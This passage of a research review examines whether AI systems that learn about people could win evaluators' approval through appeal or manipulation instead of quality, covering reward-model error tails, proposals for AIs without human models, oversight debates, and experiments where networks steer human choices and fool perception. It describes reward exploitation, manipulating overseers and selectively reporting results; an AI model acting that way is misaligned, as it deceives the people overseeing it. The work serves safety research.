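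The post is mainly about a different assumption, the normal distribution. Very large values are extremely rare in a normal distribution, so a design with very high approval usually has both quality and appeal. Large values are less rare in a heavy-tailed distribution. If appeal has tails lighter than an exponential curve, expected quality rises without limit as we demand more approval. If appeal is heavy-tailed, and its tails are sufficiently heavier than those of quality, expected quality may rise at first but eventually falls back to the average, because nearly all designs with very high approval get it through appeal alone.

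Even normally distributed errors can cause trouble if they depend on quality. The discussion of the post includes an example with the same variances as the right-hand column above, except that only middling designs, with quality between −1 and 1, have any error. Evaluators judge the best and worst designs perfectly, but a middling design with a large error reaches a very high approval far more often than an excellent design does on merit. As the approval bar rises, expected quality approaches 1, the top of the middling range, rather than falling to 0 as the example's author thought. With independent errors, it would grow indefinitely.

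*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa et al., 2024) examined whether real errors are heavy-tailed in reward models, the models of human ratings that RLHF uses. Developers usually penalise the model they are training for moving too far from its starting point, hoping to limit the damage from errors in the reward. The paper proved that if those errors are heavy-tailed, the model can still earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than when it started. The reward models it measured looked light-tailed, which is encouraging. But these were models of raters, and a person reading text that a system has optimised to persuade them might make different kinds of errors.

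### Systems that know little about people

Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want more research on systems that don't model people. They also worry that a mistake in a system's goal could have worse results if the goal refers to human preferences than if it refers to solving puzzles. In a small real case, a bug at OpenAI reversed the sign of the reward while researchers were training a language model on human ratings. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, and the model quickly learned to produce nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished.

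Yudkowsky had already proposed a system of this kind. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes an AI that carries out tasks for its users, but whose designers have prevented it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. It could still be extremely good at understanding material objects and technology. Its designers could have the system detect when a problem is turning into one about minds and hand it to an approved model. But it would also have to recognise anything that people have partly influenced, which in a city is almost everything, from house prices to the height of the kerbs. Alternatively, they could use only algorithms they understand, prevent the system from improving itself and have people approve each new subject it models. That would take constant vigilance, and people could not keep up if the system proposed a new subject every second.

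Arbital concedes that the restriction is very severe. A commenter on the same page doubts that anyone would give up so much effectiveness for safety. The commenter adds that if developers could nearly control an AI but got into trouble whenever it thought about people, something would be deeply wrong with the AI, and its ignorance would not protect them for long. This is a good objection to using ignorance to contain a system with bad goals. It is less relevant to the transit example, where the system may be doing what its training rewarded.

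Kumar and Garrabrant suggest research on containment, on measuring side effects without reference to human values, and on tasks with clear formal specifications, but they leave the design of a particular machine open. They also suggest that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual world would be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. They acknowledge that some information about people would still get through. Asking an AI to design a transit system gives it information about people, because the transit system is for them, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. They also acknowledge that it is unclear how to make an AI without human models useful, because human preferences are our main source of information about what useful behaviour is.

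Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, described this last difficulty in terms of bits of information. Each bit about what people want halves the range of behaviours the system might settle on, so picking out one behaviour from a million takes about 20 bits. The most useful systems will obtain and correctly interpret the most bits, but a system with that much information understands people well enough to cause the problems that Kumar and Garrabrant want to avoid.

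### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight

In a February 2021 discussion with Garrabrant about where they disagreed, Shah first argued that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task and much less on who gives the feedback. Physics requires little knowledge of people, while marketing requires a great deal. Garrabrant replied that overseers often judge how a system reached its answer as well as the answer itself, and that this kind of feedback contains a lot of information about the overseers. Shah agreed that he had missed this. He guessed that feedback on the process might multiply the information about people by ten for physics (a number he said he had made up) and add 1% for marketing.

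The point also supports Shah's main objection. If developers want to keep a system ignorant of people, they can't have people oversee its thinking, because it would learn about them from their corrections. But without those corrections, it might reach good results by any process. Suppose the transit system invents passenger numbers halfway through its calculations. An evaluator who corrects this teaches it what evaluators look for, and perhaps also not to invent numbers. Shah thinks such oversight could make systems much safer, so giving it up to keep the final audit independent might be a bad trade.

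Garrabrant accepted that these were two different risks and was not confident which was greater. He saw this as a reason to work on both, since researchers had mostly neglected systems without human models. His own reasons had also changed since 2019. The original post claimed that modelling people is very close to manipulating them "in design space". One reader found this absurd, because a police analyst who predicts which crimes will go unsolved is not close to committing the perfect crime. By 2021, Garrabrant mainly meant that an overseer who looked inside the system would struggle to tell modelling from manipulation. He thought that with twenty years' work, researchers might be able to tell whether a system was thinking about physics or about people. He had no hope of telling whether a very capable system was thinking about its overseer for legitimate reasons or in order to manipulate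 them. Nobody would need to make the second distinction if the system were forbidden to think about people at all.

Shah was more optimistic about oversight, though he agreed that it gets harder when the desired behaviour is close to manipulation. He also thought that an AI's ignorance of people would protect us only for a while. A system somewhat more capable than people could not easily deceive them if it knew little about them, but a vastly more capable system that sought resources would have a reason to learn about people and could do so quickly. He considered an approach that relies on human oversight more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as one that gives it up. He favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing, which would keep some of the benefit of ignorance without giving up oversight.

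Shah seems right about the general-purpose assistants that people want, because nobody can make those useful while keeping them ignorant of people. Garrabrant's proposal is more plausible for narrow scientific systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but those systems don't write persuasive answers for evaluators to judge.

### Removing what models learn from human text

Most developers have done the opposite of what Kumar and Garrabrant recommended. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that developers first train models on enormous datasets to imitate patterns in human language, reasoning and behaviour, and that this gives the models much of their usefulness. A developer who wanted a language model that knew little about people would have to filter its training data or remove the knowledge afterwards.

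Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes that with existing methods, it can be hard to remove all harmful knowledge from a trained model without damaging its other abilities. Its researchers instead used a classifier to find harmful information in the training data, removed it, and then trained new models from scratch. These models had less harmful knowledge and were otherwise about as capable.

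Filtering of this kind can be effective and take little computation. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested it on documents containing knowledge related to biological threats. A blocklist flagged suspicious documents, and a small classifier then checked only those. The filtering took an estimated 0.83% as much computation as training the model. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical knowledge by filtering individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, instead of whole documents. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens did less damage to other abilities than filtering documents. It also worked better in larger models. For the largest, matching an unfiltered model in the medical domain would take about 7,000 times as much computation.

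These projects removed knowledge of medicine and biological threats. None tried to remove knowledge of human psychology or of evaluators, which would probably be much harder. A medical filter can look for the names of drugs and diseases, but people reveal what flatters, frightens or convinces them in novels, product reviews and family arguments, which have no special vocabulary. Even without psychology textbooks, the training data would contain millions of examples of people persuading one another. Like a probe, a filter also needs someone to specify what it should look for, so it can't target patterns that people haven't identified.

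Text about AI systems and how people oversee them is a narrower target for removal. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the amount of text about AI behaviour in the initial training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced the models' misalignment scores from 45% to 9%, and further training weakened the effect without eliminating it. This indicates that what models read about AI affects how they behave, but the large improvement came from adding text rather than removing it. The researchers do not expect to recommend removing discussion of AI, partly because they think models would then reason much worse about the subject. A model that had never read about cheating on a badly designed reward might also be less able to recognise when it was doing so.

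Even a perfect filter might not keep a model ignorant for long. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, considered hiding information about people to stop a model from predicting what a human would say instead of answering honestly. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021), he argues that some information will almost inevitably leak, because the things people make reveal how they think. Training a model to answer questions also teaches it a lot about how its questioners understand the world. He compares the approach to "security through obscurity", in which safety depends on keeping fixed facts secret from an increasingly sophisticated opponent, and prefers methods that would work even if the model understood people well. *Truth and Advantage* makes a similar point about an AI trained not to consider the shape of the Earth. Unless its developers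 weaken it so much that it could never invent trigonometry or telescopes, it will probably come across signs of the truth once it is in use.

Researchers would also struggle to tell whether the filter had worked. They could train a second network to extract facts about people from the first network's activations, and train the first until the second failed. But a comment on Christiano's post points out that the second network must not already know those facts, or its success would not show that it got them from the activations. If the hidden fact were a random password, researchers could repeat the experiment with a different password each time, but they cannot do the same for facts about people because they cannot change what people are like and repeat all of the training.

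Developers can still make an audit more independent without making the model ignorant, by using checks that don't involve human judgement. For a transit design, they could run the proposed timetable through a simulator and measure travel times, which persuasive writing would not affect. The model might still exploit errors in the simulator, but knowing what evaluators like would not help it do so. But as one reader of Kumar and Garrabrant's post noted, transit is unusual in having such simple measures of success. For a legal opinion, or a plan to make a neighbourhood more pleasant, the evaluators' judgement may be the only measure available.

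## Studies in which machines predict human choices

The arguments about human models depend on a machine being able to learn things about people that people have missed. To test this, researchers train a flexible model on a large record of human choices and compare its predictions with those of the best theory psychologists have written down. If the model better predicts the choices of people it wasn't trained on, the theory has left something out, but most of these studies don't check whether anyone already knew what was missing.

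### How much there is to predict

A theory may predict choices badly because it is a bad theory or because the choices are largely random. To tell these apart, researchers split the variation in behaviour into two parts. If Y is the choice and X is everything the forecaster knows beforehand, then

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

The first term, the explainable variance, is how much the average choice varies with X. The second is the variation that remains among cases with the same X, which is noise to anyone who knows only X.

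Suppose half the defendants in a court each have a 10% chance of going to jail and the other half each have a 40% chance. If we count jail as 1 and release as 0, the total variance is 0.1875 and the explainable variance is 0.0225. Even a forecaster who knew every defendant's exact chance would explain only 12% of the total variance, so a theory that explained 6% would account for half of the explainable variance.

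With real data, nobody knows the exact chances. Researchers can sometimes give people the same problem twice and see how often they agree with themselves. Someone who picks option A 80% of the time, at random, will repeat their earlier answer 68% of the time, so from the 68% we can work back to the 80% that the best possible forecaster would get right. This fails when people learn as they go, because the second attempt is then a different problem. The usual substitute is a neural network flexible enough to represent almost any pattern. Its accuracy on new people serves as an estimate of how much is predictable, and the theory's share of that is

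(theory's accuracy − chance) / (network's accuracy − chance)

The network's accuracy sets only a lower bound on how predictable the choices are. A better network, or the same one trained on more data, might predict them more accurately, and the theory would then account for a smaller share of the predictable variation.

A network's better predictions are evidence that a theory is missing a pattern only if the comparison is fair. Researchers have to test both on people who were not in the training data, since a flexible network can memorise chance patterns that won't recur. They also have to give both the same information, or the network may predict better only because it had more. If the network still predicts better, the information contains some regularity that the theory lacks. The pattern is undiscovered in that sense, though gamblers or salesmen may have known about it for centuries.

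### Choosing among four options

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues made this comparison for a simple game in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning* (2026). On each turn, participants chose one of four pictures and won between 1 and 100 points. The average payout of each picture drifted over 150 turns, so people had to keep checking which was best. The researchers recruited 880 people online and kept 862, who made 617,871 valid choices.

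The standard theory is that people keep a running estimate Q of what each option is worth and correct it after every reward r:

Q_new = Q + α(r − Q)

Here α is the learning rate. If α is 0.5, someone who expected 50 points and won 70 will now expect 60. The researchers tried 48 versions of the theory, with additions such as forgetting and a tendency to repeat the last choice. The best version correctly predicted 60.6% of the choices of people it had not been fitted to, compared with 25% for guessing. A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one turn to the next, predicted 68.3%. By the formula above, the theory achieved about 82% of the network's improvement over guessing.

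To find the missing part, they built hybrids, in which small neural networks replaced pieces of the theory.

| Model | What it can represent | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Best standard theory | A running estimate for each option, with fixed equations | 60.6% |
| RL-ANN | The same estimates, with any equations | 60.8% |
| Context-ANN | Updates that also depend on the other options | 65.4% |
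| Memory-ANN | A separate memory of past rewards and choices | 68.3% |
| Unrestricted network | Almost any pattern | 68.3% |

Letting the equations take any form barely helped, so psychologists had already found about the best equations of that kind. The theory lacked memory. Memory-ANN matched the unrestricted network while keeping much of the theory's structure, with one module for rewards, another for actions, and a simple sum of the two to make the choice. Because each module had a known job, the researchers could feed it chosen inputs and plot its outputs. They found that Memory-ANN converts the latest reward into a value along an S-shaped curve instead of keeping a running average. Its memory of earlier rewards changes how steep the curve is, which determines how much a difference in points matters. The main component of this memory also predicted how fast people responded, although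 the training data contained no response times.

People preferred rising rewards, as if they expected the rise to continue, whereas the standard theory predicts the opposite. Suppose a player with α = 0.5 expects 50 points from an option. If the option pays 80 and then 60, the running estimate ends at 62.5. If it pays 40 and then 60, the estimate ends at 52.5, so under the theory the player should be more likely to stay with the option after the falling pair. People also tended to repeat one choice for long stretches and then try all four options in turn. They made an average of 5.4 of these four-choice rounds, against 2.7 in games that RL-ANN played by itself and 4.6 in games that Memory-ANN played.

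Psychologists had already described some of these habits, but no single model had captured them. The study therefore showed more about how known habits fit together, and revealed less that was new about people, than a reader might infer from the gap of nearly eight points. Eckstein and her co-authors also fitted one model to everybody, so a network could gain some accuracy by identifying the type of player rather than by describing how each player learns. Their further analyses indicate that this doesn't account for the main results, though the researchers say it may contribute.

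An earlier study of a similar game gives a reason to be careful when interpreting such gaps. Fintz, Osadchy and Hertz (2022), in *Using deep learning to predict human decisions and using cognitive models*, analysed the choices of 965 people. A network given a player's last four choices and rewards predicted the next choice 72.3% of the time, compared with 68.2% for a simple version of the standard theory, which assumes that people pursue rewards. A network trained on the choices without the rewards still did slightly better than the theory, at 69.9%. The full network's lead over the theory was largest when the four options paid about the same, and the researchers suggest that people then fall back on patterns such as trying one option after another. They add that players earned no money for doing well, which may have made such habits more common.

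### One model for 160 experiments

Each of these networks learned a single game. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, wanted one model to predict people's behavior in any experiment that can be described in words. They transcribed 160 psychology experiments into text, covering 60,092 participants and 10.7 million choices in tasks such as gambling, memory and category learning. They then trained Llama 3.1 70B, Meta's language model, to predict each participant's choices, and called the result Centaur. The training left the original parameters unchanged and added new ones equal to 0.15% of their number.

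They held back 10% of participants for testing and scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood,

−(1/T) Σ log p_t

where T is the number of choices and p_t is the probability that the model gave to what the person actually chose at choice t. Lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the specialised psychological theories 0.56 and the untrained Llama 0.58. In more familiar terms, Centaur typically gave the real choice a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the theories and 56% for Llama. It beat the theories in all but one of the experiments where they could be compared.

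Centaur also did well on experiments outside its training data. One experiment replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets. Another had players choose among three options, while the closest training experiments had two. On the three-option game, where lower scores are better, Centaur scored 0.42 and the theory scored 0.98, only a little better than the 1.10 of pure guessing. However, the theory's parameters came from a two-option game, so its poor score reflects both how badly those parameters transferred and what the theory lacks.

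Part of Centaur's lead on familiar experiments may have a similar explanation. Psychologists usually fit a theory to each participant separately and test it on that person's remaining choices. Binz and his co-authors instead fitted one set of parameters to everybody. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that this puts the theories at a disadvantage. Centaur reads everything a participant has done so far before it predicts the next choice, so it can adjust to the individual, while a theory with fixed parameters cannot.

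### What Centaur learned

Binz and his co-authors present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Part of their evidence is that Centaur's activations predicted people's brain activity, as measured in scans, better than Llama's did. When people were reading sentences, though, the correlation improved by only 0.007.

Several critics think Centaur learned something much shallower. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu tested it without the task description and without the record of earlier choices. Centaur still beat the theories when the description was missing, but did worse than they did on some tasks when the earlier choices were. Xie and Zhu conclude that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the order of people's choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate.

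*Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), by researchers at Zhejiang University, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur had predicted people best. With the instructions deleted, Centaur still beat the theories on all four tasks. With everything deleted except the choices themselves, it beat them on two. When the instructions were replaced with an order to always answer "J", Centaur didn't follow the order and still predicted the participants' real choices better than the theories did. The researchers take this to mean that Centaur doesn't understand instructions. But the text still showed that participants were not answering "J" every time, so a good forecaster would have ignored the order too. Centaur also predicted significantly better with the original text than with any altered version on all four tasks, so it does make some use of what the task is about.

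Another way to test Centaur is to let it play by itself. In ordinary prediction, the model sees what the person did before each guess, which can hide a serious mistake. Suppose someone chooses A fifty times, notices that B now pays better, and chooses B fifty times. The rule "same as last time" predicts 98 of the last 99 choices correctly, but if it started with A and played by itself, it would choose A forever.

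Namazova and her co-authors gave Centaur a game with this kind of reversal. Centaur predicted people's choices better than Llama, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. Llama's play was closer to the expected pattern. In a gambling game from Centaur's training data, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur did not. Binz and his co-authors had simulated the same game and found that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. The two teams used different measures, which may explain the disagreement. On a card-sorting test that was not in the training data, a specialised theory predicted people's choices and reproduced their behaviour better than Centaur.

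Critics also object that Centaur has none of the limits of a human mind. Science (2025) reported complaints that it could recall more digits and respond faster than a person can. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even a model that behaved like a person in such tests would not explain why people behave as they do. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises theoretical concerns about whether Centaur could be a unified theory.

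These are good objections to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but they are weaker objections to the claim that it predicts choices. A psychologist studying how people reason will regard the order of their choices as a distraction, but anyone who only wants to predict what a person will do next can use it like any other evidence. Still, some of Centaur's lead probably comes from people repeating themselves in regular ways, so we can't attribute all of it to undiscovered psychology.

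### Putting a pattern into words

A gap between Centaur's predictions and a theory's shows that the theory is missing something, but not what. Binz and his co-authors used Centaur to find what was missing in one case, an experiment where people chose between two products after seeing positive or negative ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. The language model DeepSeek-R1 read the data and proposed that people pick the product with more positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break ties. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had considered this combination of two familiar rules. It fitted the data better than the three strategies in the original study, but its score of 181.7 was still far from Centaur's 72.5 (lower is better).

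The researchers then looked at the ten choices where Centaur did best relative to the rule. In all of them, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. They therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average. Each product's score became

σ(x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.25x₃ + 0.125x₄) + (1 − σ)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄)

where x₁ is 1 if the most reliable expert liked it and 0 otherwise, and so on down to the least reliable. If only the best expert likes one product and only the two worst like the other, the strict rule always favours the second. The weighted version favours the first whenever σ is above about 0.62. It scored 71.7, so people now had a rule of one line that fitted as well as a model with 70 billion parameters. Nothing in the rule is strange, and a psychologist could have thought of it. Centaur's contribution was to show which ten choices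 to look at.

*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) examines a pattern that people found much harder to guess. Judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home, and by law the decision should depend on the defendant's risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan trained an algorithm to predict the judges' decisions and found that the mug shot alone accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation, depending on the measure. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predicted chance of jail 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest, compared with a difference of 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

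The algorithm's predictions remained about as informative after Ludwig and Mullainathan controlled for race, age, gender, skin colour, attractiveness and how dominant, trustworthy and competent a face looks. Together, these features explained 22.3% of the variation in the predictions. They then paid participants for correct guesses about whom the judge would jail. This is a stricter test than comparing the algorithm with a theory, because people may respond to features they cannot put into words. The participants' guesses were modestly accurate, but the algorithm still predicted a great deal that the guesses did not.

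To find out what the algorithm had detected, the researchers needed pairs of faces that differed in little else. They took a mug shot and used a second program to alter it gradually until the algorithm's predicted chance of jail was as high or as low as possible. They showed the resulting pairs to online participants, who guessed which face had the higher prediction and learned after each guess whether they were right. Participants began only slightly above 50% and soon reached nearly 70%. When asked to describe the difference, many of them mentioned how well groomed the person looked. A separate group rated real mug shots for grooming, and their ratings correlated with the algorithm's predictions. The researchers then made new pairs that did not differ in grooming, and participants named a second feature, a heavier or rounder face.

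Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 points less often than the least heavy-faced. People who worked in a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known that either feature was linked to jailing. The researchers did not name the features themselves, to avoid reading their own ideas into the pictures.

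Of the four main studies, this one comes closest to the medicine case. Judges are experienced and make serious decisions, yet nobody had noticed that something they saw every day predicted those decisions. After a short training session, however, online workers could see the pattern and describe it in ordinary words. It was hidden only because nobody had looked for it in the right way, which is a weaker sense of "hidden" than the hidden-pattern claim requires. The two features explain only part of what the algorithm found, and nobody has yet named the rest.

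The study doesn't establish that grooming influenced the judges. Grooming might be a proxy for something else they could see, although the researchers found no sign that it was just a proxy for drug use, mental illness or poverty. They ran an experiment in which ordinary people played the judge, with criminal records and mug shots that the researchers had randomly altered. Participants were more likely to jail the less groomed and less heavy-faced versions. Because the alterations were random, the faces must have affected these decisions, but the participants were not judges and their decisions were hypothetical.

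### Where flexible models added little

Flexible models don't always predict much better than simple ones. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used the same data to predict six life outcomes. The data came from a study of American children that began with 4,898 families around the time of a birth and interviewed them repeatedly until the child was 15 (*Neighborhood collective efficacy and children and adolescents' externalizing behaviors across development*). Many teams used machine-learning methods designed for prediction. Even the best predictions were not very accurate, and they were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model.

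The errors depended strongly on which family the teams were predicting and only weakly on the method they used, which suggests that a better method would not have helped much with the same information.

At least three explanations are possible, and the result fits all of them. Much of what happens to a family may be chance, such as an illness or an employer closing down. The causes may be real but missing from the interviews. Or a few thousand families may be too few for a flexible model to learn from. The last is plausible because, in Eckstein et al.'s study of the four-option game, the network's lead over the theory grew with more training data, in a dataset of over 600,000 choices. If that is the explanation, a small gap in a small dataset is weak evidence that no patterns exist.

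The Challenge is also a poor guide to how predictable evaluators are, because its outcomes came years after the interviews, with many chance events in between, whereas an evaluator reads an answer and approves it a minute later. It is still a useful warning against assuming that enough data about people makes their lives predictable. An assistant that can guess how someone will answer the next question may be unable to predict whether they will lose their job.

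### One person, and what would change their mind

A model can predict differences between groups and still predict individual choices poorly. In Ludwig and Mullainathan's data, judges jailed about 23% of defendants, and the rate was 20.4 percentage points higher in the quarter that the algorithm ranked most likely to be jailed than in the quarter it ranked least likely. If judges jailed the middle groups at least as often as the bottom quarter, they jailed at most about 38% of the top quarter. Even for a defendant in the top quarter, then, the best guess was release.

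A network's 68% accuracy in predicting choices is an average, so it doesn't measure how well the network understands each player. Its predictions may be nearly certain when one option is clearly best and close to guesses when the options are similar, which is when knowing the person would matter most. In *SimBench* (2025), which compares models' answers with the spread of human answers, Centaur did worse on questions where people agreed and better as their answers became more divided. Predicting divided answers helps in forecasting surveys, but knowing that a group splits 60 to 40 doesn't reveal which side a particular person will take. Binz and his co-authors want to add age, personality and social background to Centaur's training data, and *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes work under way to include such details. Researchers separately study models' activations to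 learn what assistants already infer about the people they talk to.

Much of what helps predict people's behavior, such as a voter's age or the earlier choices Centaur relies on heavily, can't be changed to influence them. The preference for rising rewards might be more useful, because whoever sets the payouts could make them rise and see whether people stay. Eckstein and her co-authors let the payouts drift at random, so their data can't show whether this would work. Other researchers have trained networks to choose what people see or win, then counted how often the networks' choices changed what people did.

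## Experiments that steer human choice and perception

A network that predicts people's choices can be used to train a second network to change those choices. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) did this for three simple games in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, then tested the second networks on new people. Other researchers altered photographs until neural networks misclassified them, then tested whether people's judgements shifted in the same direction. These experiments come closer to testing the hidden-pattern claim than prediction studies do, because a machine finds a way to influence people and researchers then measure its effect.

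### Practising on an imitation

Dezfouli and his co-authors began with a recurrent network that predicts the probability of each possible next action from what a player has done, seen and won. They trained it on records of people playing an ordinary version of the game. In *Models that learn how humans learn*, Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) had already tested this kind of network on 101 people who pressed two buttons to earn snacks. It predicted their choices better than standard learning models. Healthy participants were less likely to repeat a press that had just earned a snack, and the network reproduced this pattern, while the simplest of those models predict the opposite.

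The researchers then froze the imitation network and trained a steering network against it. The steering network decided what the simulated player would see or win, and was rewarded when the player did what the researchers wanted. Real people would have been far too slow for this training, which ran for up to 900,000 steps in the simplest game.

Finally, new people played online against the steering network. In two of the games, the imitation network received each choice the person made and passed a summary of their history to the steering network.

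### Three games

In the simplest game, players repeatedly picked one of two squares and saw a smiling face if it paid or a sad face if it didn't. Before each choice, the steering network decided whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't favor one by giving it more rewards. Even so, 157 new players picked the target square 70% of the time.

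The next game tested self-control. Players had to press the space bar when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared on a tenth of the 350 turns. The steering network could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about the individual player. People made an average of 11.7 errors when the network chose the order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random, an increase of 23% but only about two extra mistakes in the whole game.

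The last experiment was a ten-round trust game in which people played the investor and the steering network played the trustee. In each round, the investor received 20 units and could send some to the trustee. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the trustee returned a share of the tripled amount. The researchers trained one network to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' total earnings equal. The first earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random, and the second left a smaller gap between the players' earnings. The investors who faced random repayments had played earlier, to provide data for the imitation network, so part of the difference might come from who signed up each time.

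Equal earnings also required steering. If the investor sends x units and the trustee returns a share r of the tripled amount, the investor ends the round with 20 − x + 3xr and the trustee with 3x(1 − r). These are equal when

r = 2/3 − 10/(3x)

If the investor sends 10 units, the trustee should return a third so that both end with 20. If the investor sends fewer than 5, no repayment can make the round equal, so even the fair network first had to get cautious investors to send more. Both networks did this with generous early repayments, so a cautious investor would have had trouble telling in those rounds which network they were playing.

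### What the steering networks exploited

Dezfouli and colleagues ran the networks against simulated players, examined the moves, and could then describe much of the steering in words. In the game with squares, the steering network tended to put rewards on the target square when the player was likely to pick it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to pick that one. In the self-control game, it showed the rare shapes more often towards the end, when people make more mistakes, but spread them out so that players would not become alert. The trustee that maximised its own earnings built up trust, then sharply cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. The researchers left open how these tactics relate to the biases psychologists have already named.

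The players' choices weren't necessarily irrational either. They saw only the outcome of the square they chose, so if the target square had rewarded them more often, they had good reason to prefer it. The steering worked partly by controlling what evidence the players saw, and anyone who saw the full reward schedule could have worked out what was happening. An evaluator is in a similar position to the players when an AI system chooses which of its test results to report.

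Training on the imitation of people contributed to the effect, at least in simulation. The researchers trained another steering network against Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm, and it got the algorithm to pick the target 73% of the time. The same network got the imitation of people to pick the target only 58% of the time, and the network trained on that imitation got Q-learning to pick it 55% of the time. The tactics were therefore fitted to a particular kind of learner, and a good general strategy for handing out rewards would not have done as well.

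Dezfouli and colleagues used an imitation network with ten units for the game with squares and one with only three for the game of trust. In such a restricted setting, a few numbers summarising a player's history were enough to steer the player, without a deep understanding of people.

The researchers didn't report asking players whether they noticed anything. The experiments are good evidence of influence, but they don't test whether players could have identified it if warned to look.

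### Photographs altered to fool networks

Wei Dai's comparison of human judgement with trained classifiers suggests that images built to fool a network might fool people too. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018). Nobody can read the weights of a brain, so they altered each photograph to fool ten networks at once, hoping that it would also fool people. They also blurred the networks' input roughly as the eye does away from the centre of vision. The alterations were visible, but too small to change how a person with unlimited time would generally label the picture.

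Thirty-eight people saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast patterns that interrupted further processing. They then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". On some trials neither label was right, such as when the picture showed an aeroplane that the researchers had altered so that networks would label it a dog. People chose the label that the alteration favoured more often than chance. They would not have done so if the alteration had only made the picture harder to see.

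When one label was right, people made more errors with the original alteration than when the researchers turned it upside down before adding it to the image. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found an increase of 4 to 9 percentage points in an experiment of the same design, reported in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*.

The 2018 pictures generally didn't fool people who had no time limit. Elsayed and colleagues gave two possible explanations. More time may protect people better, because the brain can feed its first interpretation back into earlier stages of vision. Or people with more time may be just as vulnerable, but to images that researchers can't find using networks without such feedback. The first explanation is reassuring for evaluators, who have minutes to read an answer. If the second is right, the pictures failed more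 because of the limits of the 2018 networks than because people with more time are hard to fool.

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit differently, by letting people view two altered versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as they liked. They asked which version looked more like, say, a cat. The photograph might be of an omelette, so its real subject didn't determine the answer. Around 390 people took part in each of three experiments. Their choices leaned in the direction the networks predicted, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 on a scale from 0 to 255.

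Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects. They designed their alterations against networks trained to resist small changes. Viewers saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine kinds of animal. About 90% of their answers no longer named the original animal, and when the researchers aimed for a particular replacement, people chose it 60% of the time. Alterations designed against an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

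| Study | Viewing time | Size of change, out of 255 levels | Choices in the intended direction | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 63–71 ms | up to 40 | significantly above chance | 50% |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest change | unlimited | up to 2 | 52% | 50% |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 200 ms | about 20 on average | 60% | 11% |

Gaziv and colleagues limited the total change to a picture, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), to 30, where each δ is the change to one of the picture's 150,528 numbers on a scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, this is 30/√150,528, or about 0.077 per number, which is about 20 levels out of 255. Random changes of that size hardly affect what people see, so the pattern of the change matters a great deal. But 20 levels is still ten times the smallest change that Veerabadran and his co-authors tested, and a total of 30 is nearly a quarter of the typical difference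 between two unrelated photographs, which is about 130.

### Whether viewers noticed

Gaziv and colleagues report no test of whether viewers noticed the alterations. The altered pictures often contained recognisable features of the new animal, so a viewer who reported a dog may have been looking at something that did resemble one. Elsayed and his co-authors ask whether such experiments fool the viewer or change what the picture shows, which becomes harder to answer as the effects get larger. An approval is false only if the evaluator gets a fact wrong, and it is unclear what the right answer is for a photograph of a frog with a dog's features added.

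The side-by-side experiments are a closer test of the hidden-pattern claim, because people could compare both versions and take their time. When shown a single altered picture, they rarely misclassified it, so the alterations were not changing its apparent subject. People also chose differently from the same pair of pictures when the question changed, so they weren't just picking the sharper image. But the researchers did not warn participants and then test whether they could say what had swayed them, which would be necessary to support the claim.

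The effect was also very small. If an alteration decides a share p of choices and the rest are coin flips, people will choose as intended with probability

p + (1 − p)/2

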